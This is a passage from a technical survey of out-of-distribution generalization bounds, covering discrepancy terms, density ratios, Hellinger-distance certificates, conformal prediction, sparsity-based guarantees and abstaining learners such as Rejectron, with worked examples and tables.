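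If the class has a finite VC dimension, one can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs. But λ includes a test error, which can't be computed without test labels. Anyone with enough of them can measure the error of h directly and doesn't need the bound. Without test labels, two problems can produce the same data but have very different values of λ, as in the interleaved samples, where λ was either 0 or 0.99. In the running example, λ is 0 only because we assumed a limit on the target's slope. This difficulty is common. In the survey by Redko and colleagues, 16 of the 24 entries in the overview of learning bounds contain a term that cannot be estimated.

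### Matched features with the wrong labels

Because λ cannot be measured, many methods try to reduce the two terms that can, by matching feature distributions while keeping the training error low. Zhao and colleagues, whose lower bound applies when label proportions differ, also constructed an example in which the proportions are equal and this strategy still fails completely.

The training inputs x are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below. The test inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. A rule that assigns label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and label 0 elsewhere is perfect on both. Let the feature be z = x + 1 for negative inputs and z = x − 1 for positive ones. Then z is uniform between 0 and 1 in both training and test, but a training input has label 1 when z is above 1/2, and a test input has label 1 when z is below 1/2.

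For each value of z, any rule that uses only z is therefore right on one of the two distributions and wrong on the other. Its training and test errors add up to 1, so a rule with no training error is wrong on every test input.

The three-term bound holds both before and after the feature-matching transformation. For rules that assign label 1 to an interval, the transformation lowers the discrepancy from 1 to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1. Unlabelled data can reveal the discrepancy but not λ, so a designer who watches only the training error and the discrepancy will think the method has succeeded. Zhao and colleagues mention that feature matching failed in practice between two sets of digit images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers).

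### Density ratios

All the bounds so far add a term for the shift, a form that Adcock and colleagues consider too pessimistic. Bounds based on density ratios multiply instead. Let p and q be the densities of P and Q, and let w(x) = q(x)/p(x). If P covers every input that Q can produce, then

average test error = average over P of w(x) · |e(x)|.

If w never exceeds B, the average test error is at most B times the average training error. For instance, if the test inputs come only from the upper half of the training interval, w is 2 there and 0 elsewhere, and the bound is 0.02. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a version that tolerates a few large ratios:

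average test error ≤ √(average of w²) · √(average of e²),

where both averages are over P. The survey by Redko and colleagues lists bounds of this multiplicative kind that use the χ² and Rényi divergences, two measures of how uneven the ratio is.

None of them applies when Q is uniform between 0 and 1.2. The ratio is 5/6 on the training interval, but beyond 1 the training density is 0 and the ratio is infinite. One sixth of the test probability lies there. We can only split the average:

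average test error = 5/6 × average training error + 1/6 × average error beyond 1.

The training data bound the first part of the average error, but bounding the second part requires another assumption. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the error at any input beyond 1 is at most 1, and the total average error is at most 0.175. This is well below 0.41, even though it assumes no limit on slopes. The bound is this low only because most of the test probability is still inside the training interval.

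### A certificate for large networks

A Lipschitz constant for a large network is hard to compute, and a density ratio may be infinite. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoid both problems by using the *Hellinger distance* H, which satisfies

H² = 1 − ∫ √(p(x) · q(x)) dx.

The Hellinger distance H is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they don't overlap. In general the distributions are over input–output pairs, but under covariate shift H equals the distance between the input distributions. For the running example, with Q uniform between 0 and 1.2, the integral is √(5/6), so H is about 0.295.

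The bound treats the model as a black box. It uses only the mean and variance of the loss on training-type data, and it assumes only that the loss has a known maximum. Suppose a classifier has error ε under P, and let ρ be an upper limit on H. As long as ρ² ≤ 1 − √ε,

test error ≤ ε + 2C√(ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε),

where C = ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²).

Weber and colleagues derive the general bound from the determinant of a matrix of inner products, but for classification error the bound has a simple geometric interpretation. The functions √p and √q are vectors of length 1, and the cosine of the angle θ between them is 1 − H². The error ε is the squared length of the part of √p that lies where the model is wrong. So √p makes an angle a, with sin²a = ε, with the space of functions that are zero wherever the model is wrong. Because √q is at an angle θ from √p, its angle with that space is at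 most a + θ. The test error is therefore at most sin²(a + θ), which expands to the formula above. The limit on ρ ensures that a + θ doesn't exceed 90 degrees.

The formula gives these values for the largest possible test error:

| Hellinger distance | Training error 1% | Training error 5% | Training error 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 12.9% | 32.4% |
| 0.2 | 14.0% | 23.8% | 46.2% |
| 0.3 | 25.4% | 36.9% | 60.5% |
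| 0.5 | 53.7% | 66.0% | 85.9% |

Suppose the share of spam rises from 30% to 70% and nothing else changes. The Hellinger distance is then 0.289. For a filter with 5% error before the change, the certificate is about 35%, but the error can't rise above 12%, even if all the filter's mistakes are on spam. The certificate is higher because it covers every shift of the same size, including shifts that concentrate on the filter's mistakes.

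Weber and colleagues computed certificates for an EfficientNet-B7 network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes, and for a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, which has ten. They also certified two language models, BERT on Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The certificates include a margin for sampling error and hold with 99% probability. As far as the team knew, these were the first non-vacuous certificates for models and datasets of this size.

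One test compared the certificates with real errors under 100,000 random changes in the class proportions of CIFAR-10 and Yelp. The errors stayed within the certified limits and clearly below the upper one. Another test used handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 colored green and the rest red in training, and the colors swapped in the test data. A classifier that relied on color was perfect in training and failed after the swap. On mixtures of the two datasets, the certificate was close to the actual error. This follows from the formula, because with ε = 0 the bound equals the share of swapped digits in the mixture, and a classifier that relies only on color gets all of those wrong.

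They also compared their Hellinger certificate with two based on Wasserstein distances. The data came from two overlapping bell-shaped clusters in the plane, and the shift moved every point by the same amount. The Wasserstein certificates became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed.

Whether the Wasserstein or the Hellinger distance is smaller depends on the kind of shift. If training and test inputs lie on interleaved points 0.005 apart, the Wasserstein distance is 0.005, but the Hellinger distance is 1 and a certificate based on it is useless. If 1% of the probability mass moves a distance of 100, the Wasserstein distance is 1 and the Hellinger distance is 0.07.

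To apply the certificate to an actual shift, a user also needs an upper limit on the Hellinger distance. For covariate shift, the user could in principle estimate it from unlabelled inputs, but Weber and colleagues acknowledge that doing so for realistic data is largely an open problem. Without an estimate, the certificate gives the worst error for each size of shift, but the user has to guess how large the shift will be.

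Work on Wasserstein certificates has continued. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) uses many clients, such as hospitals, that each hold their own data to certify how a model will do on a different population of clients. In experiments that made new populations by applying affine transformations to the data, the real risk stayed within or below the certified region. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) concerns models trained to do well on the worst distribution within a chosen distance. Guaranteeing robustness on test data usually requires training with a larger distance than the one expected in use, but too large a distance can make the model worse on ordinary data. *Concave Certificates* (2026) questions how well a Lipschitz constant measures robustness, since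 ReLU and tanh units both have a constant of 1 but differ in robustness.

### Guarantees for a declared class of shifts

Another approach replaces the limit on the error with an interval that contains the true output with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformal prediction* does this for any model. One method is to set aside 99 examples that the model hasn't trained on and record the size of its error on each. The interval for a new input is the prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest of these errors. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100, so the interval contains the true output at least 90% of the time.

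The coverage probability in conformal prediction is an average over all inputs, and coverage may be much lower for some kinds of input. No method can guarantee exactly 90% coverage at every input without further assumptions. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes a guarantee between average coverage and coverage at every input. The user chooses a class of weighting functions f. Each non-negative f in the class defines a covariate shift in which the density of test inputs is proportional to f(x) · p(x), where p is the original input density. If the class consists of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions, the prediction intervals have at least the chosen coverage under all of these shifts.

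Their method replaces the single cutoff for misses with one that varies with the input and belongs to the same class of functions. It fits this cutoff by *quantile regression*, which finds a curve that a given share of the data falls below. The fit includes the new input, whose miss is unknown, so the method repeats the fit for each possible value of that miss. At the best fit, the share of misses below the cutoff is balanced under every weighting in the class. This balance also applies to the new example because it enters the fit on the same terms as the others.

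The method of Gibbs and colleagues can guarantee coverage within groups, even if the groups overlap. With ten groups and 9,999 examples set aside, a group that makes up 10% of the population gets coverage between 90% and 91%, provided the misses have a continuous distribution. An exact guarantee is impossible for richer, infinite classes of shifts, so they penalize complicated cutoffs and estimate how far coverage under each shift departs from the target.

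These guarantees don't require a smooth target or an accurate model, though a poor model leads to wide intervals. But they only cover shifts that reweight the training inputs. If P is uniform between 0 and 1, reweighting can favor inputs near 1 but can't produce an input of 1.2, where p is 0. The procedure will still return an interval for 1.2, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

The table compares the assumptions of these bounds. Its last column gives the value of each bound on the average error when Q is uniform between 0 and 1.2, outputs are between 0 and 1, and there is no sampling error.

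| Bound | Loss | Model | Target | Shift | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance between inputs | Size of the error | Limited slope | Unchanged, limited slope | Known distance | 0.41 |
| Wasserstein distance between pairs (Hou and colleagues) | Lipschitz | Limited slope | May change, but changes add to the distance | Known distance, including outputs | Up to 0.61 |
| Discrepancy and λ (Ben-David and colleagues) | Obeys the triangle inequality | In a chosen class | Some model in the class does well on both distributions | Known discrepancy | 0.16 |
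| Density ratio | Not negative | Any | Unchanged | Bounded ratio, no inputs outside the training support | None |
| Hellinger distance (Weber and colleagues) | Known maximum | Any | May change, but changes add to the distance | Known distance, below a limit | 0.175 |
| Conformal intervals (Gibbs and colleagues) | Any measure of the miss | Any | Unchanged | Reweighting in a declared class | None |

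If Q instead puts all its probability on 1.2, none of these methods can bound the error below 1. Even the discrepancy bound, the lowest in the table, rises to 1.005.

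## When training and test data share a geometry

A distance between inputs helps to bound an error only if nearby inputs have similar outputs. This depends on which features are recorded and how the distance weighs them. Every bound that contains a distance therefore assumes a *common geometry*, meaning that one distance, set of features or surface describes both the training and the test data, and that inputs close together in it have similar outputs.

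### A feature that the target ignores

Suppose the running example has a second feature. In training, the first feature covers the interval from 0 to 1 and the second is always 0. As before, the model is within 0.01 of the target on all training inputs, and the target and the model each have a slope of at most 2. The query now has 0.5 as its first feature and 10 as its second. In a straight line, the nearest training input is 10 away, so the Lipschitz bound is

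|e| ≤ 0.01 + 4 × 10 = 40.01.

But if the target and the model both use only the first feature, the model's error at the query equals its error at the training input with the same first feature. The distance in that feature is 0, so the bound is 0.01.

The lower figure holds only if the model and the target both ignore the second feature. If only the target ignores it, the model's output can still move by 20, and the bound is 20.01. For example, if the target is always 0.5, the model h = 0.5 + 2x₂ is exact in training and wrong by 20 at the query. Changing the model's second input from 0 to 10 shows whether its output depends on that feature. The training data can't show this for the target, because the second feature never varied.

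We can write both figures as cases of one bound with a separate slope limit for each feature:

|e(x)| ≤ |e(x₀)| + L₁ · |change in feature 1| + L₂ · |change in feature 2|.

The first figure uses L₂ = 4 and the second uses L₂ = 0, so choosing a distance means choosing how much each feature can matter. L₂ also depends on the units. If the second feature is a length in meters, converting it to kilometers reduces the change from 10 to 0.01 but raises L₂ from 4 to 4,000. Someone who rescales the data but keeps L₂ = 4 will get an incorrect bound of 0.05.

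Common geometry takes several forms, and each can fail in its own way.

| Training and test data share | Where a bound uses it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A distance | Slope, curvature and Wasserstein bounds | The target changes sharply between nearby inputs |
| Overlapping support | Density ratios, conformal intervals | Inputs that are rare in training are common in use |
| A low-dimensional surface | Slope limits along the surface | Test inputs lie off the surface |
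| Relevant features | Guarantees for rules that use few features | The model uses a feature that changes |

### Distance along a surface

Inputs with many features often occupy only a small part of the feature space. If all inputs lie on a horseshoe-shaped curve of length 3 whose ends are 0.1 apart, a target that rises by 1 per unit of length along the curve differs by 3 between the ends. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 if we measure distance along the curve, but at least 30 if we measure it in a straight line.

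Training can also require fewer samples when the inputs lie on a surface. A million samples leave gaps of at least 0.25 in a 20-dimensional cube, but the gaps can be as small as 0.0005 on a flat square sheet inside it. The test inputs must lie on the same surface for these gains to hold, because a slope limit along the surface does not restrict the target anywhere else.

Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, assume that training and test data both lie near one low-dimensional surface, and argue that a model's smoothness matters only along it. The surface is unknown, so they approximate it with data augmentation, such as erasing random patches of an image. For each test input, they make ten altered copies and record the share of copies that the classifier assigns to the most common class. This measure requires no test labels,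 and it correlated strongly with test accuracy across more than 3,000 models and 100 pairs of training and test data.

But a correlation isn't a bound, since a classifier that gives every image the same label would get a perfect smoothness score. Ng and colleagues also note that the choice of augmentation implicitly defines the surface. Erasing a patch of an image usually leaves a dog recognizable but can turn an 8 into a 3.

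### Rules that use few features

The bound of 0.01 in the two-feature example relied on P and Q matching on the relevant feature. The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues generalizes this to yes-or-no rules that use at most k of n features. It holds because whether the model and the target disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If P and Q match on those features, the disagreement has the same probability under both, so the test error equals the training error.

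The training error itself can be bounded with the result of Blumer and colleagues, but the learner has to search over all choices of k features. If the rules on any fixed k features have VC dimension at most d, then the whole class has VC dimension at most

4d + 10k ln n.

Rules that compare a weighted sum of three features with a threshold have d = 4. If the three features can be chosen from 1,000, the class has VC dimension at most 223, and the formula of Blumer and colleagues gives a sample size of about 290,000 for an error of 5%. With a million features to choose from, the sample size rises to about 550,000. For threshold rules that may use all million features at once, it would be more than a billion.

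The match between training and test data has to include the model's features, as the red pixel example showed, and it has to hold for the joint distribution of the features. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each "yes" half the time in both training and test data, but their joint distribution changes because they are always equal in training and always opposite in testing. If the target is the first feature and the model returns the second, the model is right on every training input and wrong on every test input.

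The learner doesn't need to know which features the target uses. The theorem covers every rule in the class that fits the training data, but for each rule it covers a different set of test distributions. Checking whether the theorem covers a particular test distribution Q therefore requires knowing the target's features, or at least a list that is sure to contain them.

Aaronson and colleagues also allow an approximate match. Let P(E) be the probability in training of an event E, meaning a set of values of the relevant features, and let Q(E) be its probability in use. The *weight ratio* is the smallest value of P(E)/Q(E) over all events with Q(E) at least ε. If the ratio is at least r, a set of mistakes with probability ε in use has probability at least rε in training, so a large enough training sample will probably reveal it. The number of examples needed grows by a factor of about 1/r.

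For yes-or-no rules on the interval from 0 to 1, let Q again be uniform between 0 and 1.2. Inputs above 1 have probability 1/6 under Q and 0 under P, so the weight ratio is 0 for any ε up to 1/6. For ε = 0.25, the ratio is 0.4. The theorem can therefore guarantee an error of at most 25%, but it can't guarantee 10% with any number of examples.

If no rule in the class fits perfectly, the guarantee becomes

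test error ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε,

where opt is the smallest training error in the class and λ is the joint error. The match must then hold on the features used by the trained model and by the rule that achieves λ. With opt = 5%, λ = 12% and an exact match, the bound is 17% plus ε. With r = 0.5, it is 34% plus ε. The number of examples now grows like 1/(rε)².

### Rules that use few directions

Rotating the coordinate axes can turn a rule that uses one feature into a rule that uses all of them. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to rules that depend on only k directions in the input space, where each direction is a weighted sum of features. P and Q must match when projected onto the subspace spanned by the directions that the target and the model use, but they may differ arbitrarily in all perpendicular directions.

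This freedom is too great without a further restriction. Let g(z) be 1 if the integer part of z is odd and 0 if it is even, and consider the rules g(w · x), where w is any vector of length 1. Each rule uses the same g and depends on a single direction. Take inputs at 2, 4, 8 and so on along the first axis, and choose w so that the binary digits of its first coordinate are the desired labels. Each doubling moves the next digit to just before the binary point, where it determines whether the integer part is odd. A suitable w therefore exists for any labels on any number of these inputs, so the VC dimension is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

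Aaronson and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting the rules to a fixed number of polynomial conditions of limited degree. Classifiers built from piecewise linear networks have this form. The VC dimension then grows at most linearly with the number of features n. It grows only with ln n for rules that use k of the original features. Linear growth is unavoidable for the larger class because it includes all linear thresholds through the origin, which have VC dimension n.

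### A test from California to Texas

To see how sparsity works on real data, Aaronson and colleagues used the 2024 American Community Survey to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained on people in California and tested on people in Texas, keeping only people in the 30 occupations most common in California. This left 81,451 people in California and 58,797 in Texas. After they converted categories to yes-or-no columns, the data had 711 columns, 287 of them from the features normally used for this task.

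The model was a logistic regression with a penalty on the size of its weights, and this penalty sets many of them to exactly 0. Weakening the penalty lets the model use more columns. The table gives balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for the two income groups), averaged over five random splits of the California data.

| Columns used | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy in Texas |
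|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 102 columns, around the point where the model began to use columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. Aaronson and colleagues describe this as an association rather than a test of the theorem's condition. They compared columns one at a time, but the condition concerns joint distributions, and nobody knows which features the true relation uses.

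The practical benefit of sparsity was also small here. Choosing the penalty by accuracy on held-out Californians would have selected the model with 449 columns and lost only 0.6 percentage points in Texas. The steep fall to 77.3% came after the penalty was nearly zero. A weak penalty permits larger weights as well as more columns, so the number of columns may not be the only cause of the fall.

### Similarity relative to a space of functions

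One can also define similarity by choosing a space of functions. Raginsky and Recht assume that each function in the space has a norm, a number that measures its size or roughness. The dissimilarity D between the training and test data is the largest root-mean-square value that a function in the space can take on the test inputs if it has norm 1 and is 0 at every training input. If D is 0, the values of a function in the space at the training inputs determine its values at the test inputs.

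Their first theorem concerns the model h with the smallest norm among all functions that fit the training data exactly. Let g be the function with the smallest norm that fits the training and test data together. If the norm comes from an inner product, so that Pythagoras' theorem holds, then

mean squared test error of h ≤ D² · (‖g‖² − ‖h‖²).

The function g − h is 0 at every training input, so by the definition of D its root-mean-square value on the test inputs is at most D · ‖g − h‖. Because h has the smallest possible norm, g − h is perpendicular to h, and Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖g − h‖² = ‖g‖² − ‖h‖².

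To apply this to the query at 1.2, suppose the training values are exact and define the squared norm as

‖f‖² = f(0)² + ∫ f′(x)² dx,

with the integral running from 0 to 1.2. The model h then joins the training points with straight lines and stays constant after the last one, at 1. A function with norm 1 that is 0 at 1 can reach at most √0.2 at 1.2, so D² = 0.2. If the target continues from 1 with slope 2, it rises by 0.4, and fitting its value at 1.2 adds 0.2 × 2² = 0.8 to the squared norm. The bound on the squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the error is at most 0.4, which is exactly what it is.

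For a single test input in a space of this kind, the two sides are always equal. Raginsky and Recht show that the bound is sharp for several test inputs. For any limit on the target's norm that is consistent with the training data, some target within that limit brings the error as close to the bound as we like.

D depends only on the inputs. For the spaces used in kernel methods, users can compute it by finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The other factor depends on the test outputs, because g has to fit them. Before those outputs exist, a user must assume a limit on the target's norm, much as the Lipschitz bound requires a limit on the target's slope.

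The space also determines which changes in the data affect D. In the two-feature example, if the space contains only functions of the first feature, moving the second feature by 10 leaves D at 0. If the space also contains functions that vary with the second feature, D can be large for the same data.

Probability enters only after this argument. Suppose that the examples are independent draws from P, that the target f belongs to the space, and that D never exceeds R. Treat the next draw as the test input. The expected squared error after m examples is then at most R² times the expected increase in the squared norm when the model also has to fit example m + 1. If we add these increases for m from 1 to n, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total is at most ‖f‖², because no smallest-norm fit has a larger norm than the target. For at least one sample size between 1 and n, the expected squared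 error is therefore at most

R² · ‖f‖² / n.

The cancellation works only if the test input has the same distribution as the next training example. If the test input comes from Q instead, the inequality for fixed data still holds, but the increases no longer add up to a bounded total.

### How much training data lies near each test input

Smoothness becomes more useful if we also know how much training data lies close to each test input. A simple method predicts the output at x by averaging the outputs of all training examples within a distance r. If the target's slope is at most L, using neighbors instead of x itself causes an error of at most Lr. Let P(B(x, r)) be the probability that a training input falls within r of x. About n · P(B(x, r)) of the n examples will do so, and if their outputs have independent noise with variance σ², the expected squared error at x is at most roughly

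L²r² + σ² / (n · P(B(x, r))).

A small r reduces the first term but leaves fewer examples to average. For the mean error over Q, the quantity that matters is the average of 1/P(B(x, r)) over the test inputs. If it grows no faster than r^(−a) as r shrinks, the best choice of r gives a mean squared error that falls like

n^(−2/(2+a)).

If the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube evenly and there is no shift, a equals d. A shift increases a if it concentrates the test inputs where training data are thin. Suppose P has density 2(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1, so training data are scarce near 1, and suppose every test input is at 1. A training input falls within r of 1 with probability r², so a = 2. With a million examples, L = 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical error is at most about 0.02. If P were uniform, a would be 1 and the bound would be about 0.004.

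If the test inputs are instead uniform between 0 and 1, the thinning of the training data near 1 worsens the guarantee by only a logarithmic factor. A bound based on the maximum density ratio would be useless here because the ratio is unbounded. A condition on nearby probability can hold even when the training and test supports do not overlap. In the interleaved samples on which every learner failed, neighboring training and test inputs were only 0.005 apart, so a function whose labels alternate between them would need a slope of at least 200.

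If a user knows that the target depends only on k particular features, the training examples need to be close only in those features. Without a shift, this reduces *a* from d to k.

For the query at 1.2, r must be larger than 0.2. With a slope limit of 2, the first term therefore allows an error of at least 0.4, however many training examples there are.

### Stability across several training sources

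When training data come from several sources, one can look for features that behave in the same way in all of them. Ye, Xie and colleagues, in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask how much of this stability will carry over to new sources. They define two quantities for a feature:

- Its *variation* is the largest distance between its distributions in any two sources, given the same label.
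- Its *informativeness* measures how well it separates different labels. For each pair of labels, it takes the distance between the feature's two distributions in the source where they are closest, and it averages these distances over the pairs.

The *expansion function* s then limits how much the variation can grow. For every feature with informativeness at least δ,

variation over all sources ≤ s(variation over the training sources).

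The expansion function s must be increasing, satisfy s(x) ≥ x, and approach 0 as x does. The last requirement is the substantive assumption, because it means an informative feature that hardly varies across the training sources will hardly vary across new ones either. If all sources have the same distribution, s(x) = x works. No such function exists if the background color matches the label in every training source and the match reverses in a new one.

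For a model that applies a linear classifier to its features, Ye and colleagues prove that the worst loss over all sources exceeds the worst loss over the training sources by at most a constant times s(V). Here s is the expansion function and V is the largest variation of any normalized weighted sum of the features. Checking each feature separately is not enough, because distributions can match on every feature and still not overlap jointly. For general classifiers on d features, the bound involves s(V) raised to the power α²/(α + d)², where α describes how quickly the distributions tail off. If α = d, the power is only 1/4. Ye and colleagues also construct problems in which the gap is at least a constant times s(V), so a steep expansion function can mean a real loss of accuracy.

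To find out whether expansion functions exist in practice, they computed the variation of about 2 million features from networks trained on Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles. Some uninformative features were almost constant across the training styles but varied widely over all four, so no expansion function covered every feature. They could draw one for features with informativeness of at least 0.15, but this required labelled images from the new style as well. A user who has only the training styles must assume that an expansion function exists and guess its shape.

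Ye and colleagues used the theory to choose between trained models. They subtracted a multiple of the average variation from each model's validation accuracy and picked the model with the highest result. On three image benchmarks, this raised average accuracy on unseen sources by 1.66, 1.00 and 0.63 percentage points compared with choosing by validation accuracy alone.

### When a learned representation misleads

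Neural networks usually convert an input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, before predicting an output from it. Distances between embeddings may not reflect differences in the target, even though training has made the embeddings useful for the task, because two different inputs can have the same embedding. If the target is 0 for one input and 1 for the other, any prediction from the embedding is off by at least 0.5 for at least one of them, although the distance between their embeddings is 0. The target then has two values at the same embedding, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant with respect to embedding distance.

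Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, prove a general version of this for classification. They assume that each input arises from a causal factor, which determines the label probabilities in the same way in every environment, and an environmental factor, whose relation to the label can change. A representation allows a classifier built on it to be optimal in every environment if and only if the representation keeps all the information the input contains about the invariant features.

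A representation may lose some of this information without the loss being visible in the training data. If shape and background both predict the label in training, a network can discard the shape without losing training accuracy. Methods that compress representations as much as possible can encourage this. Vuong and colleagues tested one such method on PACS, a benchmark of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, by training on three styles and testing on the fourth. When they increased the compression strength from 1 to 100, accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%, while accuracy on photos hardly changed (97.7% and 97.5%).

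A representation can also keep the classes apart in new data and still lead to the wrong labels. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) study a training objective that favours embeddings that spread out over the whole dataset but stay compact within each class. In their two-class model, the score is highest only when each class lies along its own direction and the two directions are perpendicular.

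The inputs in this model have two yes-or-no features. The first always equals the label. The second, which might be the background of a photo, differs from the label with probability δ in training. An encoder could ignore the first feature and map the two backgrounds to perpendicular directions. Its score approaches the best possible as δ approaches 0, and the best classifier on its embeddings has a training error of δ. If the relation between background and label reverses at test time, the score stays exactly the same, but the classifier's error becomes 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, the error rises from 1% to 99%.

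All four combinations of the two features occur both in training and in use, so the supports are identical. But the mismatched combinations are 99 times as common in use. A density-ratio bound on the error would give 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, which is the actual error. Zhou and colleagues' result rules out using a nearly optimal score in place of a limit on the density ratio. As they point out, it doesn't rule out guarantees that include such a limit.

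An exactly optimal score would be enough in this model as long as δ is above 0, because every encoder that achieves it permits perfect predictions. If δ is 0 in training, the background encoder is also exactly optimal, but it fails completely after the reversal, when the test inputs are combinations that never occurred in training. Using several training sources and requiring one linear transformation of the embeddings to be optimal for all of them doesn't help, because the background encoder meets this requirement too.

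The proof doesn't establish whether training tends to find such encoders. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with this objective on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training birds appear on their usual background. Its accuracy was 46.8% on birds with the opposite background and 10.9% on waterbirds shown on land. They acknowledge that many learning methods struggle to tell stable relations from unstable ones, so the experiment doesn't show that this objective is worse than others.

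They also give a sufficient condition. Suppose, as before, that the classes are equally common in training and in use, and that within each class the distribution of embeddings changes by at most ρ in *total variation*, the largest change in the probability of any event. The error of any fixed classifier then changes by at most ρ. In the example with δ = 0.01, ρ is 0.98, so the bound correctly allows the error to rise from 1% to 99%. Unlabelled test data would not reveal the problem, because each background remains equally common and the overall distribution of embeddings doesn't change.

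## Which conditions data can check

Each bound so far holds only under certain conditions, and some are much easier to check than others. Users can check some with labelled training data alone. Others require unlabelled test inputs or labelled test data, and for a few there is no evidence until the model is in use.

| Condition | Evidence | What the evidence can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Small error on inputs like the training data | Labelled training data held back from the learner | The size of the error, up to sampling error |
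| Limit on the target's slope where data exist | Labelled training data | That the limit is false, but not that it is true |
| Test inputs close to the training inputs, or a small discrepancy | Unlabelled test inputs | The distance or discrepancy, up to sampling error |
| Unchanged relation from input to output, or a small joint error λ | Labelled test data | The size of the change or of λ, up to sampling error |
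| Limit on the target's slope where nobody has measured it | None before the event | Nothing |
| Future inputs like the test inputs collected so far | None before the event | Nothing |

### What unlabelled inputs leave open

In the running example, if 17 of 100 test inputs are above 1, the input distribution must have changed, because P never produces such values. But inputs alone contain no information about how they relate to outputs. If doctors lower the cutoff for high blood pressure and 15% of patients have readings between the new cutoff and the old one, a model that was perfect before is now wrong about those 15%. The distribution of readings is the same as before, so no test that uses only the readings can reveal the change.

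A test can also detect a large shift that does no harm, such as a change in the color of a pixel that neither the target nor the network depends on.

### What a passed smoothness test means

Observed slopes can disprove a claimed limit on the target's slope but can't prove it, because the target may be steeper where nobody has measured it. Passing a test is stronger evidence for a claim when the test would have been likely to fail if the claim were false. Suppose we can measure the target's slope at 100 random points of the training interval. If the target is steeper than the limit on 5% of the interval, the chance that all 100 points miss the steep part is only 0.6%, so passing is good evidence against a steep region of that size. If the steep part covers 0.1% of the interval, the chance of missing it is 90%. If it lies between 1 and 1.2, the points always miss it because that range is outside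 the training interval.

### Declining to answer

Unlabelled test inputs become more useful if we assume that the target rule belongs to a known class and is the same in training and testing. Some test inputs will then have only one possible label, given the training data, and a learner can decline to classify the others. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a guarantee for any training distribution P and test distribution Q.

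Their learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. The target is a yes-or-no rule from a class C with VC dimension d. The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a rule h from C to the training examples.
2. Look for another rule in C that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. If there is one, decline every input on which the two rules disagree, and repeat the search on the inputs that remain.
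4. If there is none, stop, and use h on all remaining inputs.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the search stops, the remaining inputs that h classifies wrongly make up at most a share ε of the test inputs. If they made up more than that share, the search would have continued, because the target would agree with h in training and disagree with it too often on the test inputs. The learner also declines few new inputs from P, because it never declines a training input and the class is not too rich.

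For the right choice of ε, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner misclassifies at most a share 2ε* of inputs from Q and declines at most a share ε* of inputs from P, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Threshold rules have d = 1. With a million examples of each kind and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 1.1%, so the learner misclassifies at most 2.2% of test inputs. If the distribution did not change, Blumer and colleagues' formula would require only about 3,400 examples for the same error. Part of this difference is unavoidable because, for some classes, no learner can bring the sum of the two shares below a constant times √(d/n), whereas the error falls roughly like d/n when the distribution does not change.

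Suppose the training inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1 and many test inputs are at 1.2. If all the training labels are 1, thresholds of 1.1 and 1.3 both fit the data but disagree at 1.2, so the learner declines to answer. If the labels change from 1 to 0 at 0.5, every threshold rule that fits the data outputs 0 at 1.2, so the learner answers. The point 1.2 is equally far from the data in both cases, and the answer in the second case relies entirely on the assumption that the target is a threshold rule. If the true label returns to 1 beyond 1.1, the learner will be wrong at 1.2 without warning.

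### What abstaining costs

The guarantee limits how often the learner declines inputs from P, not from Q. A limit for Q is impossible in general, because the learner may have to decline everything when P and Q do not overlap. Goldwasser and colleagues show that

share declined under Q ≤ share declined under P + total variation distance between P and Q.

If Q is uniform between 0 and 1.2, the total variation distance is 1/6, so the learner in the threshold example declines at most 17.8% of test inputs. Nearly all of the declined inputs are above 1. If every test input is 1.2, the distance is 1 and the inequality allows the learner to decline them all.

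The error rate counts wrong answers as a share of all test inputs, including those the learner declines. If the learner answers only 10% of the test inputs, an error rate of 2.2% allows 22% of its answers to be wrong. The rate is also an average over the batch, so the learner may still misclassify an odd query among thousands of ordinary ones.

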